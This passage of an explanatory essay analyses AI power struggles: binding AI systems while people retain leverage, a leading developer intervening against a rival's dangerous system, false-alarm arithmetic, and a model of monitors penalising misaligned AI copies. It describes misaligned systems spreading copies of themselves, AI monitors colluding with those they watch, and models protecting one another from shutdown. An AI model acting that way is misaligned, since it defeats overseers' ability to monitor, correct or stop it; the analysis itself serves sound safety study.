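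A law that still protected people after they had lost this leverage would need an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on its goals instead. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI systems while people can still halt development, because terms set later would reflect the AI's greater strength. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a system that can commit itself to a deal can also commit itself to a threat, which makes extortion easier.

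### A leading developer that could act first

The second contest is between developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers whether the leading AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then suppress its competitors. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely. Bostrom thought that the people in charge might still hold back, since people rarely risk everything they have for a chance at much more.

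Suppose the leader has an aligned AI and sees signs that a rival's system is becoming dangerous. Its lead gives it a window of opportunity, while it can still understand the rival's system and defend against it. The case for using that window is stronger than in an ordinary race, because a misaligned system could harm everyone, including the rival. The leader could also use the time to do more work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it this way. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed both that the United States could get that far without provoking a Chinese attack and that its government would care enough about safety to slow down.

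#### False alarms

Before acting, the leader has to work out whether the rival's system is dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 10 suspected systems is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous systems but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 suspected systems, 10 are dangerous and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. If the leader acted on every flag, half of its targets would therefore be harmless.

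If dangerous systems hid their abilities and the test caught only half of them, it would flag 5 dangerous systems and 9 safe ones, so about 64% of flagged systems would be safe. Adding a second, independent test would leave about 8 dangerous systems and 1 safe one flagged if both tests had the original accuracy. But the second test would also clear one more dangerous system, and while it ran, the rival's system would keep improving and the leader would lose some of its ability to stop it.

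Whether to wait for the second test depends on the stakes. Suppose stopping a safe system does 1 unit of harm, and a dangerous system does 5 units if nobody stops it. Acting on the first test then does an average of 0.5 units of harm per flagged system. Waiting for the second test does an average of 0.3 units if no dangerous system causes harm during the delay. Waiting is worse once the chance that a dangerous system does its harm during the delay exceeds about 9%.

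If the harm from a dangerous system would be more than 9 times the harm from a mistaken stop, acting at once is better than waiting for a second test, even if the delay is perfectly safe, because the second test might wrongly clear the system. Developers who expect a catastrophe will therefore find it reasonable to act on weak evidence, and they will often be wrong. A leading company also gains commercially when a competitor has to stop, which is a reason for someone else to run the tests.

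### What changes from the case of states

The calculation above assumes that a mistake does little harm. That may be true within one country, where a regulator or court could order a company to suspend a system and let it resume if the suspicion proved false. The leader's role would be to supply evidence, since breaking into a competitor's computers would normally be a crime. If the suspected system were in another nuclear-armed country, the same 50% error rate could mean risking a war over a harmless project.

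An AI system can also be copied, so switching off one data centre may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues warn that a dangerous system might even spread copies of itself. The best time to act would then be before it had the access and skill to do so, but that is also when there would be the least evidence that it was dangerous.

There may be no single party to bargain with, because a promise by one copy of an AI system would not necessarily bind the other copies, or later versions with different goals. Mohseni's model shows why punishment would have to replace a single agreement. Suppose that aligned versions leave 10% of resources to people, while misaligned versions keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and take 30% of their resources, the average loss is 15%, which is more than aligned versions give up, and the misaligned versions die out.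 If monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss is 9%, and the misaligned versions spread.

Using AI systems as monitors adds another danger. With the same figures, if the monitors come from the population they watch, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than a third of it. Models have sometimes been found to protect one another from shutdown, so this danger is more than theoretical. It also applies to a leader that relies on its own AI to judge a rival's.

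The rival company, unlike its system, can still negotiate. It would suffer from a misaligned AI too, so convincing evidence might be enough to make it stop. But a company that believes it is the more careful developer will be slow to accept such evidence from a competitor.
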